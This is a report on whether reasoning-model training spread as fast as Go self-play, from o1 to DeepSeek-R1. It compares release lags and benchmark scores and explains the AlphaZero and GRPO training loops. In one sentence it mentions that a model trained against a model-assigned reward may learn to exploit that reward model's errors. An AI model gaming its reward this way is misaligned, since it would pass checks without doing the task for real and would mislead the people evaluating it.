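# Whether reasoning-model training spread like Go self-play, from o1 to DeepSeek-R1

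## What are Go self-play and reasoning-model training?

Go self-play and reasoning-model training both improve a program by trial and error. The program makes attempts, an automatic check scores them, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, used self-play to produce a Go program stronger than any human player, and others later built open programs the same way. In September 2024 OpenAI showed o1, a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, which anyone could download and which roughly matched o1 on mathematics and programming tests.

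### Go, and programs that teach themselves

Go is an ancient East Asian board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Under the scoring rule given in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020), each player gets one point for every intersection they occupy or surround at the end, the player who moved second gets a bonus of typically 7.5, and the higher total wins. This rule determines the winner without anyone having to judge how well the game was played.

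Go programs had stayed around strong amateur level for years, and experts thought top human level was at least a decade away, according to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026). Then in March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, by four games to one. AlphaGo combined tree search (looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing one) with neural networks (programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers). DeepMind trained the early versions of these networks on thousands of games played by human amateurs and professionals, according to *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017).

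AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, trained without human games. Its network began with no knowledge of Go and generated its own training data by playing against itself, at first with random moves. This method is called self-play. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

AlphaZero, a more general form of the same method, followed two months later. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied one algorithm to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with almost no adjustment between them. They trained a separate network for each game and supplied no knowledge beyond the rules. A finished game counted as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program generated its own training data, which was important for rivals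 because anyone with the rules, the method and enough computers could produce more.

### Language models and rewards that need no judge

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, in a text. After "the capital of France is", it should rate "Paris" as very likely. A base model is a language model that has been pre-trained to make these predictions but not trained further. If a user types in an exam question, a base model may well continue with another exam question, because exam papers list one question after another. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1, was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English.

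Chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before giving its answer. In the lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, Lambert gives the example of summing all primes below 20. The model lists 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on up to 19, adds them one at a time and arrives at 77. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of this kind before it answers. These chains can be very long. R1's responses in one public dataset averaged about 6,000 tokens, or roughly ten printed pages.

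In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training makes the kinds that score well more likely. A model might try the primes question sixteen times, and training would favour the kind of working that led to 77. DeepSeek's algorithm for this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each answer against the other answers to the same question. If four of the sixteen attempts reach 77, those four count as better than average and the other twelve as worse.

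The reward in that example is a verifiable reward, meaning that a fixed check computes it without human or model judgement. Here, the check is whether the final answer equals 77. Lambert's other example is a request for a program that returns Fibonacci numbers, where the check runs the program and tests whether the tenth number is 55. He contrasts both with a request to explain opportunity cost in economics. That request has no definitive answer, so a person, or a model trained on people's preferences, has to judge how clear and complete the explanation is.

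This kind of check evaluates only the outcome of an attempt. In Go, the score depends on the final position, not the moves that led to it. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1, for a correct final answer and a tidy format, and did not constrain the content of its reasoning. A lucky answer with bad reasoning therefore receives the same reward as a sound one. The rules of Go can score any game a program invents, but checking a mathematics answer requires a problem whose answer someone already knows.

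Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, collected 350,000 worked solutions from R1 and used them to teach step-by-step reasoning to a much smaller model. Open weights are published model parameters (the adjustable numbers) that anyone can download and run. For instance, an early Qwen reasoning model was available as a 20-gigabyte download on the day Willison (2024) wrote about it in *QwQ*. Anyone can use an open-weights model and even distil from it, but the weights don't include instructions for training one from scratch.

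### From o1 to Open-R1

OpenAI presented o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* on 12 September 2024 and immediately let ChatGPT users try an early version, o1-preview. The company said it had trained o1 with "large-scale reinforcement learning" but did not explain how to reproduce the training. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users, citing "competitive advantage" among its reasons.

QwQ-32B-Preview is an experimental reasoning model that the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba released with open weights in November 2024. The team released its similarly named successor, QwQ-32B, in March 2025. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards directly to a base model, without first training it on worked examples. This procedure is now known as R1-Zero-style training. DeepSeek-R1 is the more usable version, for which DeepSeek first collected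 thousands of worked examples and later added training for readability and general helpfulness. Open-R1 is Hugging Face's project to rebuild in public the parts of R1's training that DeepSeek did not release.

The main test for all of these is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. Each exam has 15 problems with numerical answers, so a program can grade it. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the 2024 problems on a single attempt, against 12% for GPT-4o, its ordinary model at the time. o1's score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and to 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000. A fair comparison therefore uses the same number of attempts for each model, usually one.

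Even then, AIME scores are a coarse measure. The two 2024 exams contain 30 problems in total, so each problem is worth more than three percentage points. Hugging Face's *Open R1* team warns on its project page that scores can vary a good deal between runs. When it re-measured the largest model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, it got 63%, where DeepSeek had reported 70%. R1's 79.8% is ahead of o1's September figure by less than two problems, so the two results are better treated as a tie.

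AIME also measures the kind of task that verifiable rewards train models to do. In OpenAI's tests, human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin on mathematics and coding, but not on some language tasks. A model that matches o1 on AIME has matched it on problems with checkable answers, but the score is poor evidence of its other abilities.

### Four ways to date the spread

The natural way to measure spread is by the lag between a leader's first public demonstration and a follower's matching result. "Matching result" could mean any of at least four events, which happened at different times.

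The loosest is that a follower shows a system that does recognisably the same thing, perhaps less well. QwQ-32B-Preview qualifies because it wrote out long reasoning as o1 did, and Willison called it "clearly inspired by" o1. It was also rough, and in the model card, *QwQ-32B-Preview*, Qwen warned that the model could mix languages or reason in circles without reaching a conclusion.

A stricter milestone is for a follower to equal the leader's measured strength. For reasoning models, this means equal scores on tests such as AIME. Go programs would ideally play the leader directly, but outsiders could not arrange this because DeepMind never made AlphaZero available for download. Wu instead measured his open program KataGo against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, so the claim that open Go programs caught up rests on a somewhat indirect comparison.

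DeepMind published its Go self-play method in full, with Silver and colleagues setting out the search, the quantity that training minimises, the number of training steps and the hardware. OpenAI published nothing comparable for o1, and a follower, DeepSeek, supplied the missing account. Until then, Lambert wrote in his newsletter Interconnects, reasoning models had been an industrial research area "without a clear seminal paper" (*DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*).

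It is debatable whether DeepSeek's account was "full." Two weeks after the release, Hugging Face's *Open-R1* update listed the training pipeline and the synthetic data as still missing. By late May 2025, Hugging Face had marked only the distillation step of its three-step plan as complete, with the reinforcement learning still to come.

Finally, someone can release the weights for download, so that people can have the capability without training anything. Wu put superhuman Go networks online along with his code. For reasoning models, the date depends on how good the model has to be. People could download QwQ-32B-Preview in November 2024, about two and a half months after o1 appeared, but they could not download a model about as good as o1 until R1 in January 2025, about four months after o1.

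People who copied AlphaGo Zero had the recipe from the start and mostly needed engineering and computers, while people who copied o1 also had to work out the recipe. If both took the same number of months to copy, that would suggest o1 was the easier one. But many more organisations with large computing clusters were probably chasing OpenAI in 2024 than DeepMind in 2017, which would shorten the time taken to copy o1 for reasons unrelated to the method.

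### The hypothesis

This report tests the hypothesis that a reward which a program can check makes a capability cheap and easy to copy. If an automatic check supplies the training signal, a follower needs only problems, a checker and computing time, all of which it can collect or buy. It doesn't need the leader's data or experts to write example answers.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's own paper, comes close to this view. It concludes that the key to unlocking reasoning in a pre-trained model is hard questions, "a reliable verifier" and enough computing for reinforcement learning, not large-scale human annotation. That conclusion is about how to produce the capability. It doesn't follow that others can copy it cheaply, because one of the ingredients could be scarce.

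The hypothesis requires a method to be both cheap and easy, and a method can be one without the other. DeepMind described AlphaZero's method openly, which made it easy to understand, but the company used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games, which few others could afford to do.

If reasoning-model training spread like Go self-play, independent groups should reach the leader's scores within months, at a cost well below the leader's and without training on the leader's outputs. Capabilities that lack a good checker should spread more slowly. Lambert notes that open-source projects quickly replicated the basics of this kind of reinforcement learning, which is some early support.

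The most serious evidence against it would be a hidden ingredient, most obviously the base model. Lambert reports that several sources think reasoning training only became workable with base models from about 2024 onwards. If so, training with a checkable reward is an inexpensive last step after building a very expensive base model, and only those who already have such a model can copy the method cheaply. The leader's outputs are another candidate. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some web pages in their base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though they say they did not include such text on purpose.

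The hypothesis would also be weaker if checkable capabilities spread slowly. Software engineering is already a difficult case, because tests exist but take a long time to run. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning there for that reason, and Guo and colleagues report no great improvement over the company's earlier model. Guo and colleagues also say that a dependable reward for writing is difficult to construct, and that when a model assigns the reward, the model in training may learn to exploit its errors. If good writing still spread from leader to followers as quickly as contest mathematics did, something other than the checker would have to explain the speed.

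## How long did each take to spread?

Reasoning models spread somewhat faster than Go self-play, counting from the day each leader announced its result. DeepSeek matched o1 at contest mathematics 130 days after OpenAI announced o1. Facebook released a superhuman open Go program about 195 days after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. A different starting date, or a stricter standard for matching the leader, can nearly erase this difference or make it very large.

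### Go, from AlphaGo Zero to KataGo

DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. People outside the company started rebuilding it within weeks, though none had matched it yet. The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto put the code for Leela Zero online before the end of the month. He had far less computing power than DeepMind, so he asked volunteers to run self-play games on their own computers and send them in. Progress was slow. Wu describes Leela Zero as a multi-year project and adds that bugs held back the first 10 to 15% of its training.

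DeepMind's AlphaZero preprint followed in December 2017, but it only slightly raised the level of Go play that other programs had to reach. In DeepMind's own match, AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

Chinese developers already had strong programs. Tencent's Fine Art won Japan's UEC Cup for Go programs in March 2017, seven months before AlphaGo Zero, so its early strength can't have come from DeepMind's self-play paper. It makes more sense to count Fine Art as a follower of the original AlphaGo. In January 2018 it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie despite giving him a two-stone handicap. Golaxy, from another Chinese group, beat Ke in an even game that April.

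One game against one player is weak evidence, though a win after giving a champion two stones is hard to attribute to luck. The bigger problem for measuring spread is that both programs were closed and commercial, so nobody outside could download them. Wu, writing in 2020, knew of nowhere that Golaxy's developers had published their methods. The two programs show that other organisations had the capability by early 2018, but not how they got it.

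Open programs reached this level in May 2018. That month, Tencent released a second program, PhoenixGo, and Facebook released ELF OpenGo, both with their trained networks. A WeChat team had built PhoenixGo from the AlphaGo Zero paper, and it had won an international tournament for Go programs in April.

ELF has the clearest record against people, winning all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. If the games were independent, a program with an 86% chance of winning each one would win all 20 less than 5% of the time. So ELF was almost certainly far stronger than these players.

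It's harder to say whether ELF was as strong as AlphaZero, because games against humans can't rank two programs that both beat every human. Outsiders had no access to AlphaZero, so they could only compare the open programs with one another and see whether later ones were much stronger than ELF.

KataGo, which Wu wrote at the trading firm Jane Street, overtook ELF in 2019, but not by a huge margin. Wu ran three matches of 400 games each between them. KataGo won 239 games when both programs could examine 1,600 continuations per move. In the other two matches, both programs had the same thinking time. KataGo won 246 games at nine seconds a move and 254 at seven and a half, when Wu had also adjusted ELF to run faster. KataGo therefore won 60 to 64% of the games in each match. On the Elo scale, where a difference in rating predicts the share of wins, it was ahead by 69 to 96 points, give or take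 about 36.

Leela Zero also surpassed ELF. Wu rated the open programs on one scale using some 21,000 games, and Leela Zero's last few networks rated well above ELF's final one. The comparison somewhat favored Leela Zero, because its final network had twice as many layers of the main kind and ran slower, but the games gave each program the same number of positions to examine rather than the same time. Leela Zero had also trained at various points on games that stronger ELF networks generated, so its success is not a fully separate replication of DeepMind's work.

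May 2018 still seems the best date for when open Go programs caught up, because by then anyone could download a program that top professionals could not beat. ELF may have been somewhat weaker than AlphaZero at that point. Using a more cautious date of 2019, when KataGo had overtaken ELF, would make the lag for Go more than 14 months.

### Reasoning models, from o1-preview to QwQ-32B

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and published scores for both that model and the stronger o1, which gave rivals an easier and a harder target. The company did not release the full o1 for another three months. OpenAI reported that o1-preview solved 44.6% of the AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt, against 74.4% for o1. On Codeforces, a programming-contest site that rates competitors much as chess does, OpenAI put o1-preview at 1,258 and o1 at 1,673.

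On 20 November 2024, 69 days after OpenAI released o1-preview, DeepSeek put R1-Lite-Preview on its chat site and claimed "o1-preview-level performance" on AIME and on MATH, a set of competition problems (DeepSeek, 2024). By DeepSeek's account, the model was ahead of o1-preview in mathematics, about level in coding and behind on other tasks. Users could read its chain of thought as it worked, but they couldn't download the model. DeepSeek promised that open models were "coming soon".

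Qwen released QwQ-32B-Preview about a week later with open weights. Qwen reported a score of 50% on AIME 2024, less than two problems out of 30 above o1-preview and well below o1. Within about 77 days of o1-preview's release, people could download a model that, though rough, matched its score on this one exam.

OpenAI announced the full o1 for paying ChatGPT users on 5 December, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches full o1 model with 34% reduced error rate* (2024). On 17 December, it offered developers a newer version that had been trained further after the ChatGPT release. OpenAI's *o1 and new tools for developers* (2024) reports that this version scored 79.2% on AIME 2024, almost five points above the September figure. The research group Epoch AI dates o1 to the developer release. Choosing between the two December dates changes the measured time to spread less than choosing between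 December and September.

Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on 19 December, 98 days after OpenAI's announcement. Google called the model experimental and kept its weights private. In Google's own tests, a January update scored 73% on AIME 2024, about what OpenAI had reported for o1 in September.

On 20 January 2025 two Chinese companies reached o1's level: DeepSeek with R1, and Moonshot AI with Kimi k1.5, which Lambert mentions in Interconnects as the day's other reasoning model. DeepSeek reported 79.8% on AIME 2024 and Moonshot 77.5%. Neither can have worked from the other's published account, so it's hard to attribute the speed to DeepSeek being unusually good. Without DeepSeek, Moonshot would still have matched o1 at contest mathematics on that date. But Moonshot did not release Kimi k1.5's weights, so people who wanted to run such a model themselves would have had to wait longer.

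The Qwen team released QwQ-32B in early March 2025, about 175 days after o1-preview. Qwen reported a score of 79.5% on AIME 2024, level with R1. QwQ-32B has 32 billion parameters and R1 has 671 billion. R1 uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the two models do similar amounts of arithmetic, but a computer running R1 still has to hold all 671 billion in memory. QwQ-32B fits on a good desktop machine, so in practical terms the capability spread further in March than it had in January, when R1 was released.

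### How close R1 came to o1

DeepSeek took o1's scores for its main comparison from official reports because, as *DeepSeek-R1* explains, o1's API was difficult to access from mainland China. The scores for AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond, MATH, SWE-bench Verified and MMLU match those OpenAI published for the December version of o1, so they can't be the result of careless testing by a rival. But each company tested its own model in its own way and had an interest in that model doing well.

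The table below lists the tests for which DeepSeek had scores for both models, with OpenAI's scores for o1-preview where they exist. All scores are percentages except the Codeforces rating.

| Test | What it measures | o1-preview | o1 (December) | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | contest mathematics | 44.6 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH | competition problems, mostly easier than AIME | 85.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
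| Codeforces | contest programming (rating) | 1,258 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| LiveCodeBench | recent programming problems | – | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairs to real software | 41.3 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot | edits to code in several languages | – | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | doctoral-level science questions | 73.3 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| MMLU | general academic knowledge | 90.8 | 91.8 | 90.8 |
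| DROP | reasoning over a passage of text | – | 90.2 | 92.2 |
| SimpleQA | recall of obscure facts | – | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 and o1 score about the same on AIME 2024. They differ by only about a fifth of one problem, and R1's score averages 64 attempts at each problem, so luck in any one run hardly affects it. OpenAI's own figures for o1-preview differ by more than this, with 44.6% reported in September and 42.0% in December for what was supposedly the same model.

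The Codeforces ratings are also close, with a 32-point gap that means o1 should do better than R1 about 55% of the time. These ratings are less reliable than they look because each company simulates contests in its own way. DeepSeek used problems from ten contests and had experts write test cases. OpenAI's September simulation allowed ten submissions per problem and gave o1 a rating of 1,673, nearly 400 points below the rating DeepSeek quotes for the December version. Some of that rise is probably real improvement, and some may come from a different calculation method. The safest conclusion is that R1 was far ahead of o1-preview and roughly level with o1.

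R1 compares less well with OpenAI's models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its score of 71.5% is below both the December o1 and o1-preview, so by this measure R1 had not quite reached the model that OpenAI released in September. Oddly, R1-Zero scored 75.8%, the same as o1, and the score fell when DeepSeek went on to make a more readable and generally helpful model. DeepSeek released R1-Zero's weights too, so people could download a model that matched o1 on these questions, though it was unpleasant to use.

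R1 was further behind on Aider-Polyglot, by more than eight points, which fits the small amount of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek did on software engineering. The much larger gap on SimpleQA probably has a different cause. SimpleQA tests recall of facts learned in pre-training, and practice at mathematics wouldn't be expected to teach R1 many obscure facts. The companies' ordinary models already had a similar gap, with GPT-4o scoring 38.2% and DeepSeek-V3 scoring 24.9%.

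Epoch AI (2025) counted o1 as the winner on six of eleven benchmarks and called that about as close as one could expect. The eleven include Codeforces twice, as a rating and as a percentile, and counting it once gives o1 and R1 five wins each. But R1 never leads by more than 2.5 points, while o1 leads by 4, 8 and 17 points on GPQA Diamond, Aider-Polyglot and SimpleQA. Epoch AI also expected o1 to be slightly better overall, because companies tend to publish the benchmarks on which their own models look good.

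R1 may also have seen the test, since the AIME 2024 problems were online months before DeepSeek finished collecting the text for its base model. To prevent this, DeepSeek deleted any text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question or its solution, which removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. It also took its mathematics problems for reinforcement learning from competitions before 2023. DeepSeek admits that filtering out matching text can't catch a paraphrase.

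AIME 2025 is a better test because the organisers held it in February 2025, after R1's release. R1 solved 75% of the 15 problems and o1 solved 80%, a difference of less than one problem. Neither model did much worse than on the 2024 problems, so memorised answers can't explain most of R1's score. DeepSeek does not give a source for o1's result, which can't have come from OpenAI's December report. On another contest, the 2024 AMC 12, R1 scored 143.7 out of 150 and o1 scored 141.0. Under the organisers' formula for combining the two scores, both models would have qualified for the United States Mathematical Olympiad.

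Some evidence came from outside both companies. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model on 24 January 2025. That ranking tries to correct for the length and formatting of answers. But these were early votes, and people asking everyday questions may not notice a difference that shows up on hard ones. Lambert was also cautious, writing in Interconnects that R1 seemed to be "in the ballpark", but that if he had to choose he would bet on OpenAI's model, since OpenAI had more users to satisfy and less reason to chase test scores.

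R1 had therefore matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming by 20 January, and the new exam results make that fairly certain. It still trailed o1 in some other areas, most of all in factual recall and code editing.

### Where the months went

Training took up little of either lag. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero ran for about 198 hours and the further training for R1 for about 80, less than 12 days in total. Facebook trained ELF's final network for about two weeks, according to Wu. Without this training time, the lag would have been about 118 days instead of 130 for R1, and about 181 instead of 195 for ELF. Most of the time must have gone on writing software, running experiments that failed and deciding to start the project.

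DeepSeek also needed a suitable base model. It released DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December, a month after R1-Lite-Preview and only 25 days before R1 (DeepSeek, 2024). That order makes sense if DeepSeek got the method working on a smaller model and then repeated it on V3. The R1 paper describes something like this, in which promising experiments with a model of about 30 billion parameters gave the team the confidence to scale up. The last step then went quickly because the team had already done most of the work.

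It's also unlikely that DeepSeek started from nothing on 12 September. Epoch AI argues that the company had developed most of R1's ingredients gradually during 2024, including the algorithm GRPO. If DeepSeek was already trying to build a reasoning model when o1 appeared, 130 days underestimates how long the work takes. Moonshot's simultaneous release suggests the same, since two companies are unlikely to have started from scratch in September and finished on the same day. Leela Zero has a clearer starting point, because Pascutto was openly following a paper that had only just come out.

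DeepSeek may have caught up faster on reasoning than on ordinary models. Based on a comparison of V3 with the leading American laboratories' models, Epoch AI's article estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind in how efficiently it could build ordinary models. Its lag on reasoning was closer to four months. This difference would be expected if a checkable reward makes a capability easier to copy than general ability. But the six-month figure is one analyst's guess about efficiency, while the four-month figure is based on test scores, so the comparison supports the hypothesis only weakly.

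### When to start the clock

The lag for reasoning models is shortest when counted from the release of the full o1. R1 came out 46 days after customers could first use the full o1, on 5 December, and 34 days after the developer version that DeepSeek compared it with. This lag is a fair measure of how long OpenAI's customers had o1 before they had an alternative, but a bad measure of how long o1 took to copy. R1-Lite-Preview was already running two weeks before the full o1 came out, and OpenAI had published o1's scores in September, so rivals knew what was possible long before they could try the full model.

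The lag can also be measured from September to the first model that matched o1-preview, since that was the model OpenAI released. It is then 69 days by DeepSeek's own claim, or about 77 days for a model that people could download. These figures apply only to mathematics, because even R1 still trailed o1-preview slightly on science questions in January.

For Go, the obvious alternative starting point is the end of the original AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, which Plaat dates to 15 March 2016. Counting from then, open programs took about 780 days to become superhuman, six times as long as R1 took after o1-preview. A decent argument for this date is that AlphaGo's win and o1-preview's release each showed everyone that a machine could do the task, and rivals can start work on something once they know it is possible.

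October 2017 is the better starting date for measuring how fast the method spread, because it only became public then, with AlphaGo Zero. The March 2016 version of AlphaGo still relied on human games. DeepMind took 19 months to get from that version to AlphaGo Zero, and others could hardly be expected to copy a method that DeepMind was still developing. March 2016 is the better starting date for measuring how long only one company had a superhuman Go program.

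The lag for Go was about 150 days, counting from the AlphaZero preprint in December 2017, which is almost the same as the 130 days for reasoning models. The preprint is a reasonable starting point because ELF was Facebook's replication of AlphaZero. R1's 130 days also include the time DeepSeek spent working out a method that OpenAI kept secret.

The comparisons that seem fair range from a near tie to reasoning-model training spreading about two months faster. Reasoning models look much faster only if the Go interval is measured from AlphaGo or to KataGo, or if the reasoning interval is measured from December. Measuring from AlphaGo and the full o1 gives 780 days for Go and 46 for reasoning models, a ratio of 17, but almost all of that ratio comes from the choice of dates.

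The table gives the lag in days for each of the four ways of dating the spread. The Go figures are rounded because they are calculated from months rather than exact dates, and they could be off by two or three weeks.

| Event | Go, from AlphaGo's win (March 2016) | Go, from AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | Reasoning, from o1-preview (12 September 2024) | Reasoning, from the full o1 (5 December 2024) |
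|---|---|---|---|---|
| A follower shows a similar system | about 370 (Fine Art) | under 30 (Leela Zero, still weak) | 69 (R1-Lite-Preview) | before the start |
| A follower equals the leader's strength | at most 780 (ELF OpenGo) | about 195 (ELF OpenGo), or over 440 with more caution (KataGo) | 130 (R1 and Kimi k1.5, on mathematics) | 46 |
| Someone publishes the method | before the start (DeepMind) | 0 (DeepMind) | 130 (DeepSeek, with gaps) | 46 |
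| People can download the weights | at most 780 (ELF OpenGo) | about 195 (ELF OpenGo) | about 77 (QwQ-32B-Preview, weaker than o1) or 130 (R1) | 46 (R1) |

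## How alike are the two training methods?

AlphaZero and R1-Zero both learn from attempts scored by a fixed rule, but the methods are otherwise less alike than their names suggest. AlphaZero gets most of its guidance from a tree search, which R1-Zero lacks. R1-Zero starts as a language model that can already solve some of its problems, whereas AlphaZero starts with random play. DeepSeek tried to apply AlphaGo's search to language models but abandoned the attempt.

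### AlphaZero's loop

AlphaZero uses a single neural network that takes a board position as input and outputs a probability for every possible move (Go has 362, counting a pass). It also outputs a number, v, that estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training starts from random parameters, so both outputs are useless at first.

The program chooses each move by running a Monte Carlo tree search, rather than simply playing the move with the highest probability. Silver and colleagues used 800 simulations per move during training. Each simulation follows one line of moves and replies from the current position. At every point, it favours moves that the network rates as likely, that led to good positions in earlier simulations, and that earlier simulations have rarely tried. When the line reaches a position the search hasn't examined yet, the network estimates v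 there, and the program includes that estimate in the average for every move along the line. As a result, the search visits promising moves more often.

After 800 simulations, each move's share of the visits is usually a better guide to its strength than the network's first guess, because the search takes the opponent's replies into account. Suppose the network gives three candidate moves 50%, 30% and 20%, and the search visits them 200, 480 and 120 times. The shares are 25%, 60% and 15%, so the search has found that the second move is better than the network first estimated. During training, the program picks its move at random in proportion to these shares. It also adds noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search so it keeps trying unusual moves.

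The same network plays both sides until the game ends and the rules give the result, z. Every position in the game then becomes a training example with two targets, the visit shares (π) and the result. Training adjusts the network's parameters (θ) to reduce this quantity:

l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures how badly the network predicted the result. If v was 0.2 and the player won, it is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term, summed over all moves, measures how far the network's probabilities (p) are from the visit shares. In the example with three moves it is about 1.14, and it would fall to 0.94 if the network matched the search exactly. The last term keeps the parameters from growing too large, and c sets its weight.

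The updated network plays the next games. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network first had to win 55% of its games against the current best before it could generate training data. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest network. Its Go training took 700,000 updates, each on a batch of 4,096 positions, while the program played 21 million games in 34 hours.

The loop can keep improving because the search and the network strengthen each other. The search always picks somewhat better moves than the network would alone, so the network can learn from them. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero, describes the network as learning to predict the program's own move choices, which makes the search stronger and the next round of games better.

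### R1-Zero's loop

Each step of R1-Zero's training uses 32 questions. DeepSeek puts each question into a short template with instructions to write the reasoning and then the answer, each between its own pair of markers. The model writes 16 answers to each question, or 512 in all. The answers differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.

A program then checks each answer. In mathematics, the model must put its final result in a set place, such as a box, where the checker can find it. A correct result gets a reward of 1, and anything else gets 0. A separate format reward encourages the model to keep its reasoning between the right markers.

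GRPO compares the model's 16 answers to each question, and training updates the model before it answers more questions. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Training took 198 hours, or a little over a minute per step.

The two methods train on different feedback. AlphaZero's network gets a corrected set of move probabilities for every position, whereas R1-Zero gets a score for each finished answer and has to find out by trial and error which kinds of reasoning score well.

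### How GRPO scores an answer

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on an earlier mathematics model, seven months before o1. The score that GRPO gives an answer is its advantage. For answer i, with reward rᵢ, in a group of 16, the formula is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and only the accuracy reward counts, the mean is 4/16, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer scores (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The 16 scores add up to zero.

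The scores depend heavily on how hard the question is for the model. If only 1 answer in 16 is right, it scores +3.87 and the others score −0.26 each. If 15 are right, they score +0.26 each and the wrong one scores −3.87. A rare success on a hard question therefore has a large effect on training, as does a rare failure on an easy one.

If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. *AgentMath* (2025), a later project that trains models to use tools in mathematics, adds a small constant to the denominator, so every answer in such a group scores zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) instead keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. Either way, the model learns nothing about accuracy from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong.

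In *DeepSeekMath*, every token in an answer receives the same score. If a right answer contains 6,000 tokens, all 6,000 get +1.73, including any from a dead end the model later abandoned. The score for a single answer therefore doesn't distinguish the steps that helped from those that didn't. Training can favor useful steps only over many answers, because those steps appear more often in the right ones.

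GRPO limits the update in two ways. First, it allows for the fact that the model may have changed since it wrote the answer. In a similar run on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at once, divided them into 16 batches of 512 and made an update from each, so the model had already changed 15 times by the last batch. GRPO takes the ratio of the answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one, and stops rewarding further change once the ratio leaves a set range. Second, it penalises the model for drifting away from a reference copy. DeepSeek replaces this copy with the latest model from time to time so that the penalty doesn't keep the model close to its starting point throughout a long run. *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* both leave out the penalty to let the model explore more freely.

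GRPO appealed to DeepSeek mainly because it requires one fewer neural network. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for training language models by reinforcement learning, needs a second model to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. *DeepSeekMath* notes that this value model is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and computing. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. This makes it less like AlphaZero, which uses a similar prediction, v, to estimate the outcome of an unfinished game.

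### Where the two loops differ

| | AlphaZero in Go | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | random parameters | a base model pre-trained on text |
| Source of new problems | games against its latest version | a fixed set of questions with known answers |
| Role of search | 800 simulations before each move | no separate search |
| Length of an attempt | one game, often 200 moves or more | up to 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 |
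| What the check covers | every move's legality and the result | the final answer and the format |

AlphaZero can start from random parameters because every finished game of Go has a winner, even when both sides play at random, so there is always a result to learn from. A language model with random parameters would write gibberish and get all 16 answers wrong, so every score would be zero and it would never improve. R1-Zero therefore needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. DeepSeek-V3-Base solved 15.6% of the AIME 2024 problems before any reinforcement learning. If that rate held for every problem, a group of 16 answers would contain at least one right answer about 93% of the time, though the rate surely varied a lot between problems. Researchers dispute how much of R1-Zero's final ability was already in the base model.

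Self-play also gives AlphaZero an opponent that keeps pace with it. Both sides use the same network, so the games stay close however strong the program becomes. A fixed set of questions gets easier as the model improves. A model with a 95% chance of answering a question correctly will get all 16 attempts right 44% of the time, and at 99% this rises to 85%. When every attempt is right, the group provides no further training signal for accuracy. The same is true when every attempt is wrong, which is the usual result if the model has only a 1% chance of success. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, which would raise the chance of at least one success on such a question from 15% to 47% but requires four times as many samples.

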